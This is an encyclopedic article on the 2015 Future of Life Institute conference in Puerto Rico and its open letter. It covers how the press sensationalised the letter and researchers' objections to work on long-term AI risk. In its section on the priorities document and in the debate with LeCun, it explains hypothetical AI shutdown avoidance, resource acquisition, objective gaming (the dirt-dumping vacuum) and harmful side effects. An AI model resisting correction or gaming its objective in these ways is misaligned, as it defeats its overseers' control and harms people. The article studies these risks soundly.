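# Press coverage and criticism of the 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference and open letter

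## The closed meeting in San Juan and the text of the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015, within a year of its founding, it held a closed conference on the future of artificial intelligence in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Six days after the meeting ended, FLI published "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter", which called for more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society. Many news reports presented the letter as a warning that machines might take over. Some AI researchers replied that any such danger was remote, or that talk of it drew attention away from more pressing problems. The organizers presented the letter as the view of mainstream AI research.

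The dispute depends on a distinction between near-term harms and long-term risk. Near-term harms, such as lost jobs, privacy violations, software failures and accidents, come from AI that is already in use or soon will be. Long-term risk is the possibility that very capable future AI escapes human control, with human extinction as the worst case.

### Who met, and who paid

Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of the participants and lists five of them as co-founders of FLI: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, the Harvard statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. FLI's own interest was in long-term issues. A University of Washington news item of 14 January, *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015),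 described it as a volunteer organization then focusing on risks from human-level AI.

By contrast, nine of the eleven members of the scientific organizing committee came from AI research or AI companies, according to the conference page, Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They included all three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought a year earlier, as well as Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The two members from outside the field were Tegmark and the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

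On the conference page, FLI credits the funding and organizational support to Tallinn, itself and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that Tallinn also co-founded. CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), instead named FLI as the organizer and FLI and Tallinn as the funders in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. An earlier version of that article, CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, lists FLI and CSER as joint organizers and Tallinn as the only funder. Tallinn was a main backer in all three accounts. He had put money into several institutes concerned with long-term risk, and he spoke on that subject at the conference.

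The caption of the group photograph lists 79 people. They included machine-learning researchers (such as Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton), economists, philosophers, lawyers (including Google's general counsel) and a few investors. Ten worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which both study the dangers of advanced AI. Elon Musk, who had already warned publicly about advanced AI, attended. Stephen Hawking, whose name appeared beside Musk's in much of the coverage, is in neither the photograph nor the list of participants.

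### Why no reporters

FLI planned the meeting for at least six months without alerting the press and invited no journalists, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In the week after the letter came out, the organizers declined to give the magazine a complete list of attendees, though FLI later put one online.

The Future of Life Institute said it closed the meeting to encourage candour. It held the conference under what it called "Chatham House Rules". The usual Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. The wording on the institute's conference page was stricter: "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission."

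Many speakers gave that permission, so the meeting was less secretive than it sounds. Galef (2015) announced for FLI in *AI Conference*, a notice dated 11 January, that most of the speakers had posted their talks. The conference page has slides for 13 of the 17 talks, but not for Musk's. There is no public record of the panel discussions, so an outsider has to judge the meeting by its programme, the slides and the resulting papers.

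### The programme

The formal part consisted of five sessions of three hours each.

| Session | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Saturday morning: overview | Ryan Calo (law), Erik Brynjolfsson (economics), Richard Sutton (human-level AI), Stuart Russell (the long-term future of AI) |
| Saturday afternoon: the economic impact of AI | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Sunday morning: "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
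| Sunday afternoon: "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Monday morning: law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

The economists asked how to gain the wealth that AI might bring with the least damage to the labour market. The lawyers and ethicists discussed liability (such as who pays when a self-driving car kills someone), military and financial systems, and criminal uses of AI. Sunday morning's session was about whether machines would ever match human ability across the board and, if so, when and how, for example through ordinary engineering or a software copy of a human brain. The organizers asked participants to leave the question of what would happen after that for the afternoon.

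Two terms from the afternoon session recur throughout the later argument. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical way to reach it. In this scenario, people build a machine as good as they are at designing AI, and it designs a better version of itself. The new version finds the next improvement more easily, and after enough rounds the machine far exceeds its makers' ability. The scenario depends on each improvement making the next one easier. If improvements instead get harder to find as the system becomes more complex, the process slows down or stops.

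In *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay written soon after the conference, Tegmark (2015) argued that such a machine could be dangerous without any ill will if its goals conflicted with human ones, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam do not hate the ants whose hill they flood. The questions set for the Sunday session, which followed from this worry, were whether people could contain such a system and whether "friendly AI", a superintelligence that shares human aims, is feasible. The panel included Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 had predicted that superhuman AI would end "the human era".

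Long-term risk was a substantial minority interest on the conference timetable, neither the purpose of the meeting nor a minor topic. The intelligence-explosion session took three of the fifteen hours, a fifth of the total. Russell's overview talk was also on the long-term future, and including it raises the share to a quarter if the four speakers that morning had equal time. Adding Sutton's talk and the session on human-level AI brings the share to half, with economics, law and ethics making up the other half. That last figure is generous, because the Sunday morning speakers were to discuss whether and when human-level AI would arrive, and danger only came up later. The breakout sessions on the beach have no listed topics.

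Tegmark also reported that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level AI "during our lifetime" above 50%. He gave no count and did not say how they were asked, and nobody outside the room can check. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in the same weeks that, according to most experts and surveys, human-level AI was at least decades away and possibly centuries. The two statements are compatible but give very different impressions.

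### The letter, paragraph by paragraph

The open letter is four paragraphs long, and the first is a short history of AI research. The signatories write that for about twenty years the field has concentrated on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them, where intelligence means roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. They list recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering.

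The open letter's second paragraph says that once a technique becomes commercially useful, small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts investment that leads to further improvement. It describes a broad consensus that AI is progressing steadily, and says AI could conceivably help end disease and poverty. The paragraph ends with the letter's first caution, that it is important to study how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", though the letter does not name any.

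In the third paragraph, the signatories recommend that researchers work on the social benefit of AI as well as on its capability. They cite as a precedent a 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. They ask for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and then comes the letter's other cautionary phrase, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They say the work will need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and they refer to an attached document for examples. In the last paragraph, a single sentence, they describe such research as important, timely and possible to start today.

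That is the full letter, as it still appears online in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It contains no mention of superintelligence, extinction, weapons or robots in revolt, and no call for a pause or a law. But "do what we want them to do" is broad enough to cover both a faulty vacuum cleaner and a machine that resists being switched off, and a signatory could have had either in mind. Readers had to open the attachment for the details.

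### The priorities document

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the letter's attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Daniel Dewey was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The 23 January version has nearly four pages on short-term questions and just under three on long-term ones.

The short-term part begins with jobs. The three ask which occupations machines will take over and in what order, what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers, and whether a basic income or better schooling would help. They then turn to law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks, so the three ask what legal framework would allow the safety benefit to be realized. They also raise privacy under mass surveillance and whether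 a ban on autonomous weapons could work.

The rest of the short-term part is computer science, under four headings:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification has no unwanted effects.
- Security: keeping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: letting people correct a system after it has started to run.

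Verifying an AI system does not guarantee its validity. A proof about the system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. The document's example, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when its designers should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

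Russell, Dewey and Tegmark begin the long-term part by justifying the research. Researchers disagree widely about whether AI will surpass people at most mental tasks in the foreseeable future, but few would say with great confidence that the chance is negligible. Confident experts have also been wrong before. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". They therefore argue that a modest investment in research makes sense, much as home insurance does for someone who does not expect a fire. The comparison supports only a modest investment and does not show that harm is likely.

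They then apply the same four headings to much more capable systems, and the passage on control comes closest to the newspapers' theme. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off or having its goals changed, since either would stop it from finishing. Avoiding them becomes a "natural subgoal", even if nobody programmed it in and the machine has nothing resembling fear. Acquiring resources can also become a subgoal, since they are useful for almost any task. The three propose research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown.

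Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion are named only at the end of this passage, and mostly in quotations. One is from the AAAI panel, which had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still favoured more research. The other, from Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, could give a reporter an alarming sentence. It describes a concern that superintelligences might not act as people wish and "would threaten humanity", then asks whether such outcomes are possible at all.

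When AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that winter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) added a passage to the January version's conclusion. They wrote that people had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

### The date of release

The open letter was public by 11 January 2015, although FLI's website now dates it 28 October 2015. FLI's announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), is dated 11 January, as is CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which reproduces all four paragraphs in the wording now online. Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) reported that Musk tweeted a link to the letter on 11 January as well. The October date probably reflects a later change to the website, since the conference page also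 has a date from that month.

The letter circulated at the conference, according to a signatory's note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015). It then became public on a Sunday, and the first news reports followed on Monday 12 January, including Statt's (2015) *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* for CNET and *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) on the science site Phys.org. Three days later Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Reporters writing that Monday had the letter as it stands today, but they had an earlier version of the priorities document than the one of 23 January, and some of its wording may have differed.

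## How the press reported the letter

The letter was mild, and most of the reporters who covered it from Monday 12 January summarized it fairly. The alarm in the coverage came mainly from the accompanying headlines, pictures of robots, and warnings that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had given a few months earlier.

### Headlines, pictures and summaries

The BBC News headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was wrong, because the signatories asked for more research and did not pledge to hold any back. The story itself is better. It mentions the hope of ending disease and poverty, gives lost jobs as the short-term worry, and describes the long-term worry as how to limit the damage if an AI system in charge of infrastructure breaks down. That is milder than the priorities document, which discusses machines that avoid being switched off. But the page also has a video of Hawking, and four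 of the story's fifteen one-sentence paragraphs are about a warning he had given in December.

CNET went further with a report by Statt, which has a headline about protecting "Mankind From Machines" and opens with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though Statt also puts such a machine decades away. The picture showed Charlie, an ape-like walking robot. According to the caption, which the blog End of the Age reposted in *And just how do you stop every government or scientist…* (2015), Charlie might one day cross rough ground on the moon or be "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction".

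Statt described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not outgrow human control, although the signatories had made no such pledge. He then turned to warnings about "super-intelligent machines". His examples were a self-driving car that has to weigh the lives of cyclists against those of its passengers, and a United Nations representative's call for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. CNET's readers did learn of near-term questions like those in the priorities document, but Statt presented them as problems of superintelligence, which neither example requires.

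Phys.org and the Malaysian newspaper The Star both ran the news agency AFP's report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus*. Their versions show how much the coverage depended on pictures and captions. The text quotes only the letter and lists loss of control last of three concerns, after indiscriminate weapons and liability for self-driving cars. Phys.org ran it with a photograph of Roboy, a humanoid robot from Zurich. The Star added a caption that began "Preventing a dystopian future" and said that the signatories feared "a real threat to humanity".

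Other headlines presented the letter as a warning, such as Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* and *Scientists and Engineers Warn Of The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence*, by Luntz (2015) for the popular-science site IFLScience. IFLScience stated in a picture caption that leading thinkers wanted to act now "to prevent the creation of terminators". Both writers also quoted the letter's hopes for ending disease and poverty.

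The Verge was more careful. Its report, *Elon Musk and scientists agree* (copied at TechYes), contrasts Musk's fears with the letter's "more measured" message. The Guardian ran a fairly full summary with a still from a Terminator film and a headline that accurately described a call for research to avoid "pitfalls". The Financial Times used the headline "Scientists and investors warn on AI" but told its readers that the letter deliberately covered good effects as well as bad.

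Five of these reports compare as follows.

| Report | Warnings added from outside the letter | Near-term topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News | Hawking, December 2014 | Lost jobs |
| AFP | None | Autonomous weapons, liability for self-driving cars |
| Live Science | Hawking, December 2014; Musk, October 2014 | Jobs, machine ethics, autonomous weapons |
| Luntz, for IFLScience | Hawking's December remarks; Musk on self-replicating machines | None |
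| The Verge | Musk's earlier "Terminator-style" fears and a tweet | Jobs, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons |

Four of the five covered near-term topics, and four brought in Hawking or Musk. None quoted an AI researcher by name.

Some writers used the letter mainly as an occasion to write about AI disasters. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* lists five, including mass unemployment and flesh-eating nanorobots, all taken from other sources. Other writers joked about the subject. The Mary Sue's *A.I. Experts Sign Open Letter…* ends its full headline with "Sociopathic Nightmare" and has a picture of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It begins by making fun of bloggers' "nervous Terminator jokes". Counting mentions of killer robots in the coverage would therefore overstate how many writers meant them seriously.

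### What Hawking and Musk had said in 2014

Hawking told the BBC in early December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He expected that it "would take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

Speaking at MIT in October, Musk had likened AI to "summoning the demon", a remark repeated in socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). Shanks (2015), in *Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, also quotes Musk's guess that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and his statement that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight".

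The letter mentions neither extinction nor regulation, so reporters who wanted to write about either had to draw on these remarks. Reports could also confuse the remarks with the letter. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, from its io9 section, correctly says that the signatories did not want to ban AI research, but then says they called for "responsible oversight", which is closer to what Musk said in October than to anything in the letter.

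Supporters of the letter also made this connection. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, an early signatory, quoted both men's warnings in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (Walsh, 2015) and then introduced the letter as a reply "to such concerns". Musk made the link too. After tweeting the letter, he retweeted a joke in which the first AI, asked whether there is a god, answers "There is now".

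### Erik Sofge's complaint

The week the letter came out, the journalist Erik Sofge wrote an article in Popular Science attacking the coverage. He cited BBC News and CNET as examples, accusing them of writing from online documents without interviewing anyone involved in the letter. He said they also reused old quotations for context from Musk and Hawking, neither of whom specialized in AI, and added headlines that the text did not support. Sofge thought this method spread because it was fast and because further reporting tends to weaken the premise of such stories.

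Sofge interviewed Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, and Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI. Both objected to the press's focus on superintelligence.

Sofge was right about the two headlines and the missing interviews, but his evidence does not show that many journalists "are lying to you." The BBC put a false headline on a mostly accurate summary, and haste, which Sofge himself offered as a reason, explains this better than deceit. FLI's secrecy about the conference had also made reporting harder, although the letter's signatories were public and a reporter could have called them.

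The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was also disappointed with the coverage. In *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015), it praised an article by Rebecca Merrett on the priorities document as one of "unfortunately few serious reviews". The campaign had its own reason to want the document read, since it contains questions about autonomous weapons. FLI was less selective in public. Galef's announcement of the letter links without comment to a sample of the coverage, including BBC News, CNET, Live Science and Popular Science.

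### The case for the reporters

Reporters could still have had good reasons to write about superintelligence. The priorities document covered it, and the conference had devoted an afternoon to it. FLI described its mission as reducing existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. Hawking and Musk, who both signed the letter, also sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, as Gizmodo noted. Their views were therefore evidence of what FLI's advisers worried about, though poor evidence of what AI researchers thought.

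The letter's calm wording did not reflect everything that the people behind it believed. Daniel Dewey, one of the three drafters of the priorities document, had spoken in much stronger terms in an earlier magazine article. Gizmodo's list of disasters quotes him from that article on an AI that might tear apart the Earth to build solar panels.

On 15 January, Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He based the gift on the letter: in FLI's press release, which Robohub published as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he pointed to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and said he agreed with them. In a video, he described what he saw as the stakes: "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur."

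Sofge added an update to his article the same day. He wrote that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was. He was conceding a point about the organizers' aims, not about the letter's text or the BBC's headline. The gift came three days after the first reports, so they could not have been based on it, but it does show that it was reasonable for reporters to suspect a larger worry behind the letter.

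The headlines on the gift were wilder than those on the letter:

- The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015)
- Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*
- "Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet", on Engadget's topic page *Future of Life Institute* (Skynet is the computer network that attacks humanity in the Terminator films)

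After a gory opening, Jalopnik's writer admitted that the plan for the money was "more nuanced and less fun" than arming the public against robots. FLI again did not seem to mind. Galef's notice of the gift, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015), listed The Christian Science Monitor among the coverage.

FLI planned to award most of the grants to AI researchers and the rest to work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. By July, 37 research groups had received shares of $7 million from a programme that Musk and FLI ran with the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. Fortune (2015) told its readers that the disasters in question were not the usual Hollywood kind with terminators, so even stories about Musk's fears were not always sensational.

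In November 2015 The New Yorker published "The Doomsday Invention", Raffi Khatchadourian's long profile of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had spoken in the intelligence-explosion session. Khatchadourian wrote openly about superintelligence and had room to cover both Bostrom's argument and the doubts of AI researchers. Daily reporters had only a few hours and a few hundred words, and many of their reports quoted Hawking instead of explaining the argument.

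### Studies of AI coverage

Researchers have since studied press coverage of AI over much longer periods. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019), a sociological study, is the closest to Sofge's complaint. Galanos compiled a chronology of warnings made from 2014 to 2018 that AI was an existential threat. Many came from prestigious scientists and entrepreneurs speaking outside their own fields, whom Galanos calls "expanding experts". Galanos traced their statements from the press into policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US, and found that experts were largely absent from the debate.

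That fits the early reports on the letter, which quoted Hawking and Musk but no AI researchers. It fits the letter itself less well, since many leading AI researchers had signed it. A chronology can also show that policy documents followed the warnings, but not that the warnings caused them.

The best long-run evidence suggests that AI coverage as a whole was not gloomy. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and fears it contained. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. The number of both kinds rose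 steeply from late 2009, more than five years before the Puerto Rico conference.

The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples is a 2015 passage on why "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worry. The researchers also trained a classifier on the newspaper data and found a similar rise in this fear in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015.

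The rise is based on only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one marked paragraph in five had been marked by mistake. Horvitz had also served on the organizing committee of the Puerto Rico conference. However, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a second analysis that agrees with Fast and Horvitz on overall tone and did not support the idea that news coverage of AI is negative.

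News coverage of AI focused more on danger after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the release. They used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the relative frequency of warnings roughly tripled.

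Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. The first judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the second in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. The share describing vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to nearly 30%. These percentages apply only to sentences already labelled as danger-related, not to all AI coverage.

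None of these studies measures press coverage of the letter in January 2015. Fast and Horvitz grouped their data by year and used a single newspaper. Ryazanov and colleagues included BBC News and The Guardian, but only for 2022 and 2023. Neither sample includes CNET, IFLScience or Jalopnik. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed newspaper articles and social-media posts from 2018 onwards. These studies therefore don't show how many reports on the letter led with a machine takeover, how many quoted one of its drafters, or what readers took from them.

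Campaigners listed 1,821 articles about a different letter, which is easy to confuse with this one because FLI organized it and Musk and Hawking signed it too. Stuart Russell had the idea for it, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and its supporters released it at an AI conference on 28 July 2015. The July letter made a political demand, which The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015) gave as "ban offensive autonomous weapons", so a headline about killer robots described its subject fairly. The January priorities document had raised only the question of whether such a ban could work.

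## Researchers who called the long-term danger remote or a distraction

AI researchers who disliked the coverage objected that the long-term danger was too remote to work on, or that talking about it was a distraction that drew attention or money away from near-term harms. Neither objection depends on the other, since a remote danger could still deserve a few people's time, and a close one could still crowd out other problems. Some critics made both objections, and several had signed the open letter.

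### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, the founder of the Google Brain project and later chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was interviewed for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists there might one day die of pollution, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He thought an evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years off, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that."

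Ng also argued on technical grounds that people learn in a very different way from the programs of the time, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese texts in the world and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. If he was right, safety research on the AI of 2015 might not have applied to human-level systems.

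The Mars comparison is weaker on how long the preparation would take. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), who surveys such arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism* and rejects most of them, replies that making a superintelligence safe may take even longer than building one. If so, a long wait for superintelligence would be no reason to delay the safety work. Crowding on Mars would also build up visibly over years, whereas an intelligence explosion might leave no time to react. The strength of the comparison therefore depends largely on whether AI would improve gradually.

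### Slow progress and missing science

Erik Sofge asked several machine-learning researchers about this for a second article, *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (Popular Science, 2015). He wrote it after Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates joined Musk and Hawking in voicing concern. Sofge said he had picked the researchers for their work in the field, not their opinions.

Two of them, Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, had founded Vicarious, a start-up that Musk had invested in to keep an eye on AI. Sofge asked what the company was doing to guard against superintelligence and concluded from Phoenix's answer that it was not considering the subject. The article highlights the line that superintelligence "isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident".

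A year later, George (2016) gave his reasons at more length in *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’*. He wrote that human-level AI was many years and many fundamental discoveries away. He argued that each step towards it would probably be worth money and publicity, so companies would show their progress instead of hiding it. He also thought it very unlikely that a robot told to dry up a spill could be smart enough to find a way to dry the oceans but not smart enough to see why that would be a problem.

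Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, told Sofge that he would be baffled if anyone could build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse in the near future. He explained why in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview with Knight (2016). He said that a learning program worked through millions of examples and improved "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways", unlike a virus that rewrites its own code. Researchers still did not know how to make machines learn without labelled examples or understand a paragraph well enough to answer any question about it. Bengio still answered "Absolutely" when Knight asked whether people should already be thinking about the consequences of AI.

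Bart Selman of Cornell doubted that more computing power would produce an intelligence explosion. He told Popular Science that a task possible in principle may still be out of reach because its difficulty can grow exponentially. For example, a program that checks every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices must check 2ⁿ combinations. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, because ten more choices multiply the number of combinations by 1,024.

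This is a good argument against the idea that more hardware alone could make an AI superintelligent. It is weaker against an AI that finds better methods, because people write programs and prove theorems without trying every combination, and a machine might learn to do the same. Selman did not rule out superintelligence, and he thought "a few people" should study whether it was possible, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects of an unlikely cosmic disaster.

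### Intelligence and autonomy

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, told Sofge that people who treated superintelligence as inevitable were confusing intelligence with autonomy. This objection does not depend on when superintelligence might arrive. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew the same distinction in a statement that Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reprinted. A program can get better at a task without developing desires, but the popular fear, he said, assumes that a smart computer "will create its own goals" and have a will of its own. LeCun thought people made this mistake because the only intelligence they knew was human. "The will to dominate is a very human one", he said in City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*.

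In a half-joking Facebook post of February 2016, LeCun added that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once. He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, answered that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent machines. He wrote that the worry was about harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Tegmark made the same point with his example of the flooded anthill.

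Muehlhauser quoted a short argument by Stuart Russell about a system that can adjust *n* variables but whose objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often push the other variables to extremes if that helps it meet the objective. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. For example, a machine programmed only to maximize a factory's output might pollute a river if that increased production.

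LeCun and Etzioni were right that greater ability does not by itself create ambition. But the danger Russell described requires only a badly chosen objective and enough power to act on it. His argument also holds against George's point about the oceans, because a machine could understand that people would object and still have an objective that gave their objection no weight. LeCun's better reply was his engineering argument that designers would have to give a machine both a bad objective and great power, and then fail to notice.

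### Rutherford and Szilárd

Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, said "There won't be an intelligence explosion" and "There is no existential threat", and called this the reality for the coming decades. Sherman (2015) reprinted his statement in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*.

Russell answered that kind of certainty with an example from physics. The priorities document had already mentioned Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy. Russell, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, added that Leo Szilárd invented the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours after Rutherford's confident statement.

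The example shows that a leading expert can wrongly call something impossible, and that the missing idea can come without warning. That is a good reason not to rule a danger out, but the example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, and it is a poor guide to when a danger will arrive. AI has a long record of the opposite mistake, expecting advances too soon. Sofge noted that the field's most ambitious goals had stayed 10 or 20 years away for decades. Szilárd also had only an idea in 1933, and physicists did not achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction until 1942.

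LeCun did not rule out the long-term danger. Slate Star Codex quotes him as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it", with ethics panels like those that preceded the wide use of genetic engineering. The blog's author concluded that sceptics and believers differed mainly about when to start preparing. That describes LeCun, Bengio and Selman better than it does Ng, who saw nothing useful to do.

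### The forecasts in 2026

In January 2015, Selman said it was "much less clear" whether computers would become great programmers or great mathematicians, and that the barriers to this "may actually be fundamental".

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the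 day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a project of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. Translating a program is easier than designing one, so this is weaker evidence of greatness than the proof, but it far exceeds what Selman's doubts would have led anyone to expect.

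The other forecasts are harder to score:

- Ng's claim about algorithms was partly right. The systems of 2026 use designs that nobody had in 2015, but they are still neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and they still need far more text than a person does.
- Bengio's test of language understanding, answering any reasonable question about a paragraph, is now an everyday use of chatbots. In January 2016 he had called it "still far" away.
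- George expected companies to publicize their progress, and they did. He also expected progress to be slow, and it was not.
- LeCun and Etzioni were right that autonomy does not simply appear as machines get smarter. Companies have added it on purpose, by selling models that work as agents and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.

Ramez Naam, who collected the statements by Etzioni and others for Marginal Revolution, had expected the market to discourage companies from building machines with minds of their own. He asked who would want a self-driving car that might refuse to go somewhere or ask for a raise. Customers may well not want such a car, but they do pay for software that can work unsupervised, and Russell's argument doesn't require machines to be any more humanlike than that.

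These results weaken the case for waiting. A researcher who put off safety work in 2015 because great machine mathematicians might be impossible had less than twelve years to do it. But the results only demonstrate ability. For people to lose control of a system, it would also have to pursue something they did not want, and they would have to fail to notice or be unable to stop it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence of either condition. It also doesn't show that an AI can improve itself faster and faster, so Selman's argument about complexity could still hold for self-improvement.

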